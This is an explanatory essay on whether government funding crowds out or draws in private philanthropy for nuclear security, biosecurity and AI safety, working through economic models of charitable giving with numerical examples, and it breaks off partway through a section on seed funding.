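# Does government funding crowd out or draw in philanthropy for nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety?

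## What crowding out means and why funders of catastrophic risk work ask about it

Crowding out happens when private giving to a cause falls because government funding for it has risen. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly in ordinary charitable fields such as social services, universities, hospitals and the arts. Funders of work on catastrophic risks now ask whether it happens in their field too. These risks are events that could kill a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI.

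The question usually comes up when a foundation has funded a small field for, say, ten years and supports most of the people in it, and a government agency then starts funding the field with a budget several times larger. The foundation could leave and spend its money elsewhere, carry on as before, or give more because the field now looks more likely to last. It could also move its grants to work the agency won't fund, or pay into the agency's own programme, which is called co-funding. Schmidt Sciences and several other private funders co-funded the Alignment Project, a research fund of the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems), according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of donors to AI safety.

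### The terms

Four terms describe how public and private money can affect each other.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Private giving to a purpose falls because government money for it has risen | The state adds 100, private gifts fall by 30, the total rises by 70 |
| Complete crowding out | Private giving falls by the full amount of the new public money | The state adds 100, private gifts fall by 100, the total stays where it was |
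| Crowding in | Private giving to a purpose rises because government money for it has risen | The state adds 100, private gifts rise by 20, the total rises by 120 |
| Reverse crowding out | Government spends less on a purpose because private donors already pay for it | Donors add 100, the state cuts its budget by 40, the total rises by 60 |

Economists report crowding out as a rate, the fall in private giving per extra unit of public money. If public funding rises by 100 and private giving falls by 30, the rate is 30 per cent.

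Complete crowding out follows from a short argument in Andreoni (2019), *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* Suppose people care only about how much they have left to spend on themselves and how much the charity has to spend, and do not mind whether their contribution reaches the charity as a gift or as a tax. Take a woman who earns 1,000 and gives 100. The government now taxes her 30 and passes the 30 to the charity. If she still gives 100, she keeps 870 instead of the 900 she had chosen, and the charity gets 130 from her instead of 100. Cutting her gift to 70 restores both amounts. In symbols, with income *w*, tax *t* and gift *g*, she keeps *w − t − g* and the charity receives *t + g* from her. Both depend only on the sum *t + g*, so she gives one unit less for each extra unit of tax, as long as she was already giving at least that much.

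Andreoni does not believe that real donors behave this way. Many get a "warm glow", a satisfaction from giving itself, which they don't get from paying a tax. Donors who know little about a charity may also take a government grant as a sign that the charity is sound, and give more. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes the evidence on ordinary charities as mixed, with mostly small or partial crowding out and some crowding in, though a few of Andreoni's own estimates of crowding out are far higher.

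Reverse crowding out, in which private gifts displace government funding, gets less attention. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, a literature review by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, cites studies of American higher education in which private gifts displaced state subsidies because politicians could move tax money to things that won more votes once donors were paying. A funder of catastrophic risk work has the same worry whenever it pays for something a government needs. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and is the largest private funder of AI safety, supported the development of Cybench, a test of the hacking ability of AI models. National AI safety institutes then adopted it, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The grant may have produced a test that no government would have built in time, or it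 may have saved a government the money to build one itself. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because they can't observe what would have happened without the grant.

The usual rate can also be low even when all private giving has stopped, which matters a lot here though hardly at all for a soup kitchen. Donors cannot withdraw more than they were giving. If they give 10 and the state adds 1,000, the rate reaches its maximum of 1 per cent only when every private donor has left. A reader who saw "1 per cent crowding out" in a table would conclude that nothing had happened. Where the state gives much more than private donors, the share of earlier private giving that has been withdrawn is a better measure than the rate.

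### Giving, useful work, and what a donor ought to do

People who ask whether government money crowds out philanthropy may want to know whether it changes private giving to the field, whether it changes the total amount of useful work, or whether a particular donor should leave. They can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The crowding-out rate alone is a poor guide to how much funding a particular kind of work ends up with. Suppose donors spend 100 a year on research into detecting new pathogens. The state then announces 100 for "biosecurity", of which 80 buys vaccines for a stockpile and 20 goes to detection research. Some donors respond to the announcement by withdrawing a total of 30. By the definitions above, this is partial crowding out. Total spending on biosecurity rises by 70, but spending on detection research falls from 100 to 90. If the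 state's whole 100 had gone to detection research and donors had withdrawn 60, the crowding-out rate would have been twice as high, but spending on detection research would have risen to 140.

Whether a donor should leave a field depends on marginal value, meaning the good done by the next unit of money rather than the average unit. If the agency has taken over the field's three best projects, the foundation's next grant goes to the fourth best, and the best unfunded project in another field may well do more good. The case for leaving can hold even when no donor has left, because boards move slowly and programme officers are attached to their grantees. But if many donors leave together and drop good projects, the next grant from a donor who stays does more good. How donors behave therefore bears on the decision only as a forecast of what other funders will do.

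Donations that leave one cause may go to another. Say a foundation gives 30 a year to pandemic preparedness, the state adds 100, and the foundation moves its 30 to malaria nets. Someone who studies only pandemic preparedness will record crowding out of 30 per cent, even though total donations have not fallen and the two causes together have 100 more than before. The economist Chris Blattman remarks of this literature that whether crowding out is a social loss depends on whether donations fall overall, or at least move to work that does less good.

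Some evidence suggests that ordinary donors move to other causes when governments fund one. *Do government expenditures shift private philanthropic donations*, a study of 126,923 people in 19 countries, found that where governments spent more on health and social protection, more donors gave to the environment, international aid and the arts. Government spending was not associated with the amounts given to each sector. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2026), in *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?*, explain the pattern by a roughly fixed "philanthropic budget" that people divide among causes. This is weak evidence, because it compares countries that differ in many ways besides their health budgets, and it shows a shift in the number of donors but not in the amounts they gave.

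For a foundation, though, the law nearly fixes the charitable budget. An individual who stops giving can spend the money on a holiday, but a foundation that stops funding nuclear policy has to give the money to some other charitable purpose or keep it invested for a later year. So when a foundation leaves a field, the main question is where the money went.

### Why ordinary charities are an imperfect guide

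Nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety have different histories of government funding. Nuclear security has had large state budgets for decades, and private donors have always contributed less. Biosecurity suddenly gained large state budgets after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. AI safety had almost no public money until 2023, when the UK founded the first AI safety institute. Biosecurity therefore comes closest to allowing a before-and-after comparison, while the shift to public funding in AI safety is still under way.

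Even ordinary charities don't seem to have a single crowding-out rate that could be applied to catastrophic risk work. De Wit (2019) found that the link between donations and government funding varied between fields and even between organisations in the same field, and de Wit and colleagues think estimating a single overall effect is not very useful. Catastrophic risk work also differs greatly from the work of the average charity, and the differences don't all push the crowding-out rate in the same direction.

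Catastrophic risk work has very few donors. One of Andreoni's American estimates draws on more than 8,000 charities, so no single donor has much effect on the result. Manifund lists thirteen funders of AI safety, and by its rough figures the largest gave about seven times as much in 2025 as the next. The crowding-out rate there depends largely on what one organisation decides. Nuclear security is similar. After the MacArthur Foundation announced its exit, Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put the coming funding gap at about $5 million a year, even after counting new funders.

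The donors are also mostly professionals. Members of the public know very little about how much government money a charity receives, which is one reason they seldom react to it. This fits De Wit's 2019 finding that only highly educated people were likely to give less when the press wrote more about public funding. Foundation staff, by contrast, read agency budgets as part of the job and often know the officials who wrote them. De Wit and colleagues observe that laboratory experiments, which have few participants and a clearly visible tax, produce stronger crowding out than one would expect in a large population of half-informed donors. Catastrophic risk fields also have few donors, and most are well informed, which is a reason to expect them to respond more sharply to government funding than donors to ordinary charities do.

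The textbook mechanism, however, does not fit a foundation. The woman who earned 1,000 cut her gift because the tax had already taken the money from her. Many countries exempt foundations from tax, so the state's grant costs the foundation nothing, and it has no tax payment to recover by giving less. It would cut its giving only because the state had reduced the need. How much it cuts then depends on how good its other options are, which the standard model leaves out.

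Andreoni traces most of the crowding out that he and the economist Abigail Payne measured in ordinary charities to the charities themselves, rather than to donors, because they reduced their fundraising after receiving a government grant. This effect is probably smaller in catastrophic risk work because Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund, usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications. A grantee with a new government contract may still ask for less the next year, but it has no fundraising events to cut.

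Crowding out also depends on the kind of work being funded. A food bank can hand out the same food whoever pays for it, but a think tank that wants to tell a defence ministry that its early-warning system is dangerous cannot comfortably take the ministry's money. Coefficient Giving argues that money is less fungible in policy work than in direct services, because a group's funders affect how much influence it has and with whom. It says a right-of-centre group gains from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group that works on European policy gains from European ones. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an American advocacy group for private giving, claims more broadly that public funds weaken nonprofits as a check on government. Both have a stake in the argument, since Coefficient Giving was appealing for more donors when it wrote this and the Roundtable opposes dependence on the state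 on principle. But the think tank example holds without relying on either of them, and for work of that kind, 100 of public money may replace no private money.

Crowding in can also happen because grantees limit the share of their income that comes from one funder. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, so each dollar from someone else lets them accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main backer. A research group that counts government grants towards that balance could accept more private money after receiving one, even if no donor's opinion of the group had changed.

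Private and government funding can rise together because both respond to the same event. Andreoni points out that donors and governments both give more to the Red Cross after a natural disaster, which looks like crowding in. The same problem affects catastrophic risk funding. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, soon after governments had founded their institutes, which might look like private money following public money. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives other reasons for its present urgency, chiefly the speed of AI progress and a wish to prepare the field for a wave of new donors. AI progress also worries governments, so a rise in both budgets is weak evidence that either caused the other.

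There are three main views on what a foundation should do when a government agency starts funding its field. One is that it should leave, because the next private dollar does more good in a field the state doesn't fund. Another is that it should fund the field alongside the state, because public money makes the field more credible and covers large fixed costs that private donors could not carry alone. The third is that it should stay and pay for what the state does not, either because officials cannot fund their own critics or because they are slow. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, leans toward the third view. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly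 by supporting people whom regulators might later hire.

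## The view that donors should leave once the state pays

The advice to leave draws on a model of giving that several economists developed between 1982 and 1986. The model treats a charity's work, such as lowering the risk of pandemics, as a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it no matter who pays. The woman who cut her gift from 100 to 70 after the state taxed her 30 behaved as this model predicts, because she cared only about what she and the charity had to spend. That example had only one donor, but most of the theory concerns several donors who respond to one another as well as to the state.

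### Two donors and a tax

Suppose two donors have 100 each, and each one's satisfaction is

ln(own consumption) + ln(total provision),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit matters less than the one before, both to the donor herself and to the cause. (The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates.)

If the first donor gives *g* and the second gives *h*, one more unit from the first lowers her utility from her own consumption by 1/(100 − *g*) and raises her utility from the cause by 1/(*g* + *h*). She stops giving when the two are equal, which is when the amount she keeps, 100 − *g*, equals the cause's total, *g* + *h*. The same condition holds for the second donor, so *g* = *h* and 100 − *g* = 2*g*. Each gives 33.3, and the cause has 66.7.

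The state now taxes each donor 10 and spends the 20 on the cause. Each donor has 90 left, so the condition becomes 90 − *g* = 2*g* + 20, and each gives 23.3. Private gifts of 46.7 and public money of 20 total 66.7, as before.

If the state raises its 20 from people who do not give, the donors still have 100 each. The condition is then 100 − *g* = 2*g* + 20, so each gives 26.7 and the total rises to 73.3. Private giving falls by 13.3, which is two-thirds of the 20 in public money, so crowding out is two-thirds. This is because the donors have in effect received a gift of 20, which they spread evenly over three things: the first donor's consumption, the second donor's consumption and the cause.

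| What the state does | State spends | Each donor gives | Total for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Taxes each donor 10 | 20 | 23.3 | 66.7 |
| Raises 20 from people who do not give | 20 | 26.7 | 73.3 |
| Taxes each donor 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

In the last row the tax is larger than the 33.3 that each donor was giving. Donors cannot cut their giving below zero, so they can no longer fully offset the tax, and every extra unit of tax from that point adds a full unit to the cause. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, stated this as a general result about transfers to the poor. Donors reduce their giving by a dollar for every dollar the state transfers, so the total going to the poor does not rise until private giving has fallen to zero.

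The state does have a reason to push that far. The original 66.7 was too low by the donors' own standards, because each relied partly on the other's gift. If they could make a binding agreement, each would give 50, for a total of 100, and both would be better off.

None of this depends on logarithms. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved a closely related result, that moving income from one donor to another doesn't change the total for the cause. He first showed that, at given prices, what each donor spends on herself depends only on that total. He then added up the donors' budgets, so that their combined income equals their combined spending on themselves plus the total for the cause. This leaves one equation with one unknown, and it includes only the donors' combined income, not how much each has. In the example the equation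 is 200 = 2*G* + *G*, where *G* is the total for the cause. *G* is 66.7 whether the donors have 100 each or one has 120 and the other 80, in which case the richer donor gives 53.3 and the poorer one 13.3.

The proof holds only if everyone affected was already giving and nobody loses more than she gave. If one donor has 140 and the other 60, the richer gives 70 and the poorer gives nothing, so the total is 70. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed in *On the private provision of public goods* that small transfers among givers leave the total unchanged, but larger ones change who gives, and so change the total.

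This condition matters for foundations because one that pays no tax towards the state's programme is in the third row of the table, not the second. Even the pure model therefore does not predict that state funding will completely crowd out its grants. With the same preferences and *n* identical donors, money from outsiders reduces the donors' total giving by *n*/(*n* + 1) of the amount added, which is ten-elevenths for ten donors and half for one.

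In *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers* (1984), Roberts derived the dollar-for-dollar result independently of Warr and then asked how much a government would choose to spend. He assumed that the government wants political support from both taxpayers and recipients. In the example, a total of 100 is exactly what the taxpayers want, so one more unit barely reduces their satisfaction, while the recipients clearly gain. A government that counts both groups therefore spends more than 100. Private giving is zero at that level, because it ended when government spending reached 66.7.

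Roberts had poor relief in mind, where the recipients can vote, whereas many of the people who would benefit from preventing a nuclear war in fifty years' time cannot. In his model, recipients' political power affects only how far the government overshoots. Even if they have none, the government still spends 100, which is enough to end private giving.

### A foundation with a fixed budget

A foundation has no consumption of its own, so it divides its money among causes, including the one the state has started to fund. Warr warned that his proof does not extend directly to cases where donors fund several public goods at the same time.

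*Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a literature review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), describes a later result by the economists Cornes and Itaya about chains of donors. One donor gives only to cause A, a second gives to both A and B, and a third gives only to B. If income moves from the first to the third, the first gives less to A and the third gives more to B. The second donor then moves some of her money from B to A, and each cause receives as much as before. A foundation that funds both nuclear policy and pandemic preparedness could link donors in the same way.

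A simple model of such a foundation gives exact numbers. It has a budget *F*, which it must spend, and *k* causes that it considers equally good and that nobody else funds. The value of each cause is the logarithm of its total funding. The foundation gives each cause *F*/*k*, because with any other split the next unit would do more good in one cause than in another. The state then adds *s* to the first cause. The foundation now wants every cause to have (*F* + *s*)/*k*, so its grant to the first becomes

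(*F* + *s*)/*k* − *s* = *F*/*k* − *s*(1 − 1/*k*).

It therefore moves *s*(1 − 1/*k*) to the other causes, and it leaves the first one entirely once *s* reaches *F*/(*k* − 1).

A foundation with a budget of 100 might give 20 to each of five causes. If the state adds 10 to the first, the foundation cuts its own grant there from 20 to 12 and gives each of the other four 2 more, so all five have 22. Crowding out in the first cause is 80 per cent, but total funding for the five rises from 100 to 110. Once the state's contribution reaches 25, the foundation stops funding the first cause. The state's contribution, *s*, includes only the part of its budget that pays for the same work the foundation was funding (its relevance share), which may be much less than the headline figure.

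Few foundations regard their causes as equally good, but the model can allow for that. Suppose the foundation would ideally put a share *a* of all available money into the first cause. When the state starts spending *s* on that cause, the foundation moves *s*(1 − *a*) to its other causes, and it leaves the first entirely once *s* reaches *aF*/(1 − *a*). A foundation with a budget of 100 and an ideal share of one-fifth leaves when the state spends 25, as before. With an ideal share of four-fifths, it stays until the state spends 400. So even a foundation that cares only about results may keep funding a cause on which the state spends several times the foundation's budget, if it thinks the cause is much more important than its other options.

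Roberts found something like this redeployment in the United States in the 1930s. In 120 urban areas, private spending on poor relief fell from 71.6 million dollars in 1932 to 14.5 million in 1935, while public spending rose from 315 million to 1,035 million (all in 1929 dollars). Private spending fell by four-fifths, but the crowding-out rate was only about 8 cents for each extra dollar of public spending.

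The accounts of one large charity, the New York Association for Improving the Condition of the Poor, show that its direct relief to poor families fell by two-thirds between 1932 and 1938, from 1.68 million dollars to 0.56 million. Its other spending fell only from 1.43 million to 1.34 million. Some of this other spending went on camps and homes that also served the poor, but the association was deliberately expanding its health work. In 1939 a social work journal described the "freedom" that private agencies had gained once the state took responsibility for relief.

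These figures don't prove that public money caused the change. Private relief was still higher in 1935 than in 1929, even though public relief had grown about thirtyfold. Under the pure model, there should have been almost none. Donors may have made a special effort in 1931 and 1932 and then gone back to normal. Roberts considered another explanation, that donors gave less because the Depression had made them poorer. He replied that in the slump of 1890–94, when public relief in New York grew by only 15 per cent, the association's spending grew fourfold. The comparison weakens the case that donors gave less because they were poorer, but it doesn't help rule out a return to normal after a special effort.

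What happened next gives less support to the view that donors should leave. Cloward and Epstein, two scholars of social work whom Roberts cites, found that private agencies at first supplemented public relief and then turned to psychological counselling, much of which eventually went to families with higher incomes. The money stayed in charity, as in the model, but there is little reason to think it went to the next most valuable use.

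### Which assumptions fail, and for whom

The pure model describes ordinary donors badly. In the two-donor example, each giver keeps as much for herself as the cause has in total, so anyone whose income is below that total gives nothing. By that rule, a charity with ten million dollars a year would have no donors who earn less than ten million, but real charities of that size have thousands. Andreoni (1988) showed more generally, in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, that the share of people who give in the model shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. He concluded that the model had little, if any, predictive power.

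According to Faias and colleagues, Andreoni's argument implies that only the richest person gives when there are very many potential donors. This is plainly false for the Red Cross, which many people give to, but it is closer to the truth for AI safety, where Coefficient Giving far outspends every other private funder.

Bernheim (1986) used the same assumptions to show that donors in the model can undo even a tax on earnings, which one would expect to change how much people work. The result assumes that they all give and that none pays more in tax than she was giving. He considered such implications untenable and called for re-examining why people give.

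Andreoni responded in papers of 1989 and 1990 by assuming that donors care about the size of their own gift as well as the total, a motive known as warm glow. If ln(own gift) is added to the utility of each of the two donors in the example, they give 60 each and the cause has 120. When the state taxes each of them 10 and spends the 20 on the cause, they cut their gifts to 52.8 each, and the total rises to 125.6. Crowding out is therefore 72 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in the pure model. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990), Andreoni described the pure model's predictions as extreme and implausible. De Wit and colleagues report that laboratory tests also find incomplete crowding out.

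The crowding-out rate may differ from 100 per cent for reasons other than warm glow. In *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024), state money does not displace gifts dollar for dollar, simply because people disagree about which public goods they want. Barbieri and Malueg show that the rate can be below or above 100 per cent when donors do not know one another's circumstances. None of these models includes the charity's own fundraising, which may fall after a government grant.

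The effect also depends on how the state pays. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, compare schemes in which the state tops up private gifts. In one, each taxpayer pays a fixed share of the cost of the top-ups. A donor who gives one more unit then passes part of the cost to everyone else, and a higher rate of subsidy always raises total funding for the cause. In another, the state fixes everyone's tax in advance and spends what is left after the top-ups on the cause. Donors can undo that scheme completely, as long as no one's tax exceeds what they were giving. The case for leaving is therefore weaker when an agency offers to match a foundation's grants than when it simply adds *s*.

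A foundation that chooses its causes by marginal value probably comes closest to the pure model, though this is an inference that none of these papers tests. Such a foundation considers what its next grant would add, which depends on how much money the cause already has, whoever provided it. A household may give out of habit or because a neighbour asked. A family foundation whose founder cared about one disease has only one cause (*k* = 1 in the model), so it does not move its money to another cause when the state starts paying.

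Even at the first kind of foundation, staff can feel a warm glow of their own. A programme officer who has spent ten years building a field may want to stay associated with it. Still, if the theory applies to anyone in catastrophic risk funding, funders that compare many causes should leave first and single-cause funders should stay.

### The argument from neglectedness

Warr's model describes how donors behave, and it would make poor moral advice because its taxed donors withdraw their gifts to spend the money on themselves, while the cause remains underfunded. The advice to leave assumes that the donor is a foundation with a fixed budget, which will use the money to do good elsewhere.

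Effective altruists, who try to find where money does the most good, call the idea behind this view neglectedness. Other things equal, a donor should prefer causes that few others fund, because the best projects there still need money. If the good done grows with the logarithm of funding, the next unit of funding does good equal to the cause's importance divided by its total funding. Suppose cause A has an importance of 30, cause B has an importance of 5, and each has funding of 10. The next unit is worth 3 in A and 0.5 in B, so a donor should fund A. If the state adds 40 to A, the next unit there is worth 30/50, or 0.6, and A is still the better choice. If the state adds 90 instead, the next unit in A is worth only 0.3, and the donor should move to B.

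So whether the argument recommends leaving depends on how important the cause is, how much relevant money the state brings and what else the donor could fund. People who agree on the theory can still disagree about whether to leave if one thinks A is six times as important as B and another thinks it is twenty times as important. At twenty times, A has an importance of 100, so the next unit there is worth 1 even after the state adds 90, and the donor stays.

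The argument also holds only if, from the start, each additional dollar does less good than the one before. If a project is useless until it has a laboratory, state money that pays for the laboratory may make the next private grant more valuable.

### Experiment, then hand over

A second argument for leaving is that foundations should test new ideas and let the state fund the ones that work. A foundation answers to neither voters nor customers, so it can pay for an idea that may fail or may take twenty years to work. The public loses little if the idea fails, and if it works, the foundation can offer it to the state, which has far more money and a democratic mandate to spend it. The foundation then funds the next experiment. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, defends foundations on roughly these grounds in *Just Giving* (2018), as a way for democracies to discover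 policies that elected governments would be unlikely to try. On this view, a donor who stays after the state takes over is wasting money that could have gone to experiments only a private funder could risk.

The handover argument and the argument from neglectedness imply that a donor should leave at the same point, but they differ on what she should fund next. If neglectedness is her reason for leaving, she should fund whichever cause has the highest marginal value, which might be something as well proven as malaria nets. Under the handover argument, she should fund another experiment, perhaps in the same field.

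The most serious objection to both is that they assume the state will carry on the same work. An agency may keep a programme's name but drop the parts that embarrass ministers, or fund it for three years and then lose its budget. By then the foundation has promised its money elsewhere and the researchers have found other jobs. In the example with five causes, the first cause has 25 while the state pays, nothing when it stops, and 20 again only after the foundation returns.

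The theory also gives a reason why donors may be slow to return after the state cuts its funding. Roberts predicted that the Reagan administration's welfare cuts would not bring private charity back, because public spending would remain above the level at which private giving had ended. The fixed-budget foundation behaves the same way. If state funding falls from 100 to 60, the foundation still gives nothing, because it returns only when state funding falls below 25. This is correct by the foundation's own standards, since the cause still has more funding than the others, but it means that nobody replaces the first 75 of cuts.

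The state can seem to have taken over a field when it has barely begun to fund it. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about AI safety institutes, Reich (2025) describes his time at the American one from April 2024 to January 2025. Congress had never authorised or funded the institute. Its money was what he called "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, and only about 20 to 25 people came to a staff retreat in the summer of 2024. Stanford lent him to the government at no cost to the taxpayer, under a law that lets outside bodies, often universities or foundations, pay for people to work as federal employees. In March 2025 he worried that blanket cuts to recently hired federal staff might gut the institute by accident. Reich did not discuss whether donors should leave. But a foundation would have been badly mistaken to conclude from the government's announcement of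 the institute in November 2023 that the state was taking over, since even the institute was partly staffed with outside money.

Those who favour leaving can reply that this is a reason to check before leaving. A foundation can wait until the agency has a budget and staff, compare the agency's grants with its own past grants, and leave over several years. It can also keep a small reserve in case the state withdraws.

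Donors who stay as insurance also spend money each year that could go to causes no government funds, and their presence may weaken the state's commitment. As long as a foundation pays, a finance ministry can reasonably ask why the state should. Reich joked that one of his chief qualifications for the job was that he cost the government nothing, and a legislature could apply the same reasoning to a whole programme.

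The reply works better for work that can be restarted quickly. If a state stops buying protective masks, a foundation can start buying them again within months. But if a state closes the only laboratory that tests for a particular danger, a foundation with the same money may need years to reassemble the staff, and the danger could arrive in the meantime. Before leaving work like this, a donor would need better evidence than a first-year budget that the state's money will last.

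## The view that state money draws private money in

In the models behind the advice to leave state-funded causes, a state grant changes only how much money a cause has. A grant can also lead other donors to believe the cause is sound, pay for the part of a large project that no private donor could afford, or match each gift so that it buys more. In any of these cases, private giving may rise after the state starts funding the cause. But donors who follow the state are not always right to do so, because state money also pays for some of the work they would have funded.

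### How a grant informs other donors

Andreoni argues that a large enough gift from a donor who has looked into an organisation is credible evidence to other donors that its work is good, and that winning a government grant can have the same effect. Praise alone is not credible, on his account, because both the organisation and the donor gain if others give, and so would say the work is good in any case.

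Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, showed how a gift can be a credible signal of an organisation's quality. Fundraisers announce large early gifts, but economic theory gave them no reason to. In a model by the economist Hal Varian, a first donor who can commit to giving only once gives little and leaves the rest to the next donor, so announcing her gift lowers the total. If she can give again later, the announcement makes no difference. Vesterlund added uncertainty about quality by making an organisation's work equally likely to be useful or worthless. The first donor can pay to find out which, while the second sees only how much the first gave.

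Suppose each of two donors has 100. Each would give 33.3 if both knew that the work was useful, for a total of 66.7, and 11.1 if neither knew. Suppose the first donor then checks, at little cost, and learns that the work is useful. Giving 33.3 would not prove this to the second donor, because a donor who had not checked would also give that much to make him think she had. To be believed, she has to give more than a donor who had not checked would be willing to give, which is about 42.9 in Vesterlund's equations. The second donor then gives 28.6, more than twice what he would have given if neither had known. The total is 71.4, more than the 66.7 the organisation would have received if both donors had known its quality from the start.

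*Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2009) models the state as the first donor. The state learns how good a cause is and then sets a tax to pay for it. Donors see the tax but not the quality, so they infer the quality from the tax. A higher tax makes them want to give less because the cause has more money, but it also makes them want to give more because they conclude that the cause is better. Either effect can be larger. If a higher tax signaled poor quality, both effects would reduce giving. Heutel's estimates for American charities show crowding in, more strongly at younger charities, which donors know less well.

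He assumes that the state is better informed because it makes larger grants and so has more reason to investigate. Its grants may still convince donors less than private gifts do. The first donor in Vesterlund's model shows that a charity is worth funding by giving up her own money. Because officials spend other people's money, a government grant can convince donors only through the care the agency takes in choosing.

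How much a government grant should change a donor's mind about an organisation depends on how well the agency tells good organisations from poor ones. Suppose it funds 60 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones. A donor who knows little about 100 organisations thinks that 30 are good. The agency would then fund 18 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70, so a grant should raise her estimate that an organisation is good from 30 to 56 per cent (18 of 32). For a donor who knows the field better and thinks that 80 are good, the estimate should rise only from 80 to 92 per cent. A grant should therefore change a donor's mind most when the organisation is new or the donor knows little about it.

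The grant also increases the organisation's funding, which lowers the value of the next gift. Suppose a good organisation's results grow with the logarithm of its funding and a poor one achieves nothing. The expected value of the next unit of money is then the probability that the organisation is good, divided by its funding. If an organisation has funding of 10 and a donor thinks it is 30 per cent likely to be good, the next unit is worth 0.030 before the state grant. If the state adds 5, the donor's estimate rises to 56 per cent and funding rises to 15, so the next unit is worth 0.038 and the donor has reason to give more. If the state adds 20 instead, funding rises to 30 and the next unit is worth only 0.019.

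| Chance that the organisation is good, before the grant | After the grant | Largest state grant that doesn't lower the value of the next private unit, if existing funding is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 150 |
| 30% | 56% | 88 |
| 80% | 92% | 15 |

The donor's estimate can at most triple, however sceptical she was, because the agency is three times as likely to fund a good organisation as a poor one. On these numbers, a state grant of more than twice an organisation's existing funding always makes the next unit of private money less valuable. Donors may still give more, since few of them do this calculation. But a foundation that did the calculation would seldom raise its grant to an organisation whose budget the state had just multiplied, unless the state grant had also changed what the organisation could do with extra money.

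Information can also pass from donors to the state. Heutel accepts that large foundations may know more about quality than governments do. If they do, their gifts can draw in public money, provided they give first. *After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003) models a cause whose value only some donors know. If those donors give first, the others copy them, and the cause receives more than if everyone had given at once. AI safety had private funders before it had government institutes, so officials probably had more to learn from the specialists' grants than the other way round.

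When donors all know the value of a cause, giving in turn can reduce the total. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) reports this result from an experiment with pairs of people, in line with Varian's model. Some second givers punished an ungenerous first giver by giving less than was in their own interest, which led first givers to give more than the theory predicts. If an agency commits early to a small budget, a well-informed foundation may give more than it would have if both had decided at the same time, while the field gets less overall.

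### Making a field respectable

A state programme can also lead people to take a field more seriously. Until recently, many trustees and academics thought of losing control over AI as science fiction. Suppose a mainstream foundation's board thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the subject is serious, and that governments take up 60 per cent of serious subjects and 20 per cent of fringe ones. If a government then founds an AI safety institute, the board should raise its estimate to 25 per cent. That may be enough for a first grant, or at least a meeting with someone who works on the problem.

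The effect on universities may be larger. A head of department who takes a subject seriously may still not hire in it if colleagues would laugh and no grants would follow. A public research programme removes both obstacles, even if it changes nobody's mind about the risk. Once the department has hired someone, private donors have a researcher and a laboratory to fund.

This kind of signal can draw in private money even when the state's budget is very large. The limits in the table apply to an organisation that receives the state grant. But when a field becomes more respectable, donors also think better of organisations without state funding, and the next gift to one of them is worth more than before.

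Government spending may also convey information that private funders lack. Governments have intelligence about other countries' weapons programmes, and a government institute that tests AI models can learn things about them that outsiders cannot. A foundation that sees a government suddenly spend more on a threat may reasonably wonder whether officials know something it doesn't.

A specialist funder learns much less. If it already thought the subject 95 per cent likely to be serious, the same evidence raises that to 98 per cent. That estimate is too high if officials formed their view by talking to the specialist's own staff and grantees, because their decision then repeats what the specialist already knew. Mainstream donors can also overcount the evidence if they treat a government's interest and a specialist's interest as independent opinions, because one may be based on the other.

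Government funding also works as a signal only if it gives foundations new information. States have spent heavily on nuclear weapons and their security for decades, so a foundation learns nothing from another year's budget about whether nuclear war is a serious subject. The argument is stronger for AI safety, where government interest is recent. But closing a new government institute could undo whatever it had done for the field's reputation, and nervous trustees might withdraw funding faster than they had committed it.

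The evidence for this sort of influence is thin. De Wit and colleagues consider the research inconclusive on whether government support serves as a mark of trustworthiness, because most of it compares countries that differ in many other ways. They think foundations and businesses may also take cues from other funders, and that even officials may favour organisations that have already raised money elsewhere. Few researchers have studied how these funders affect one another.

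### Getting an expensive project started

Some projects achieve nothing until someone has paid a large fixed cost. In *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fundraising*, Andreoni added such a cost to the standard model of giving and found that seed money, a large early grant from a government or a few big donors, can help such projects.

Suppose a research centre needs 10 million to open, and three donors would each pay up to 4 million if their gift decided whether it opened. Together they would pay up to 12 million, so the centre is worth more to them than it costs. But no donor would give enough to open it alone, so one who expects the others to give nothing will give nothing too. If all three expect this, they will all be right, and the centre won't open.

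| State grant (million) | Still needed (million) | What the donors can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | All three must give, so the centre may never open |
| 2 | 8 | At least two must give, so the centre may never open |
| 7 | 3 | Any one of them can finish it |
| 10 | 0 | Nothing more is needed |

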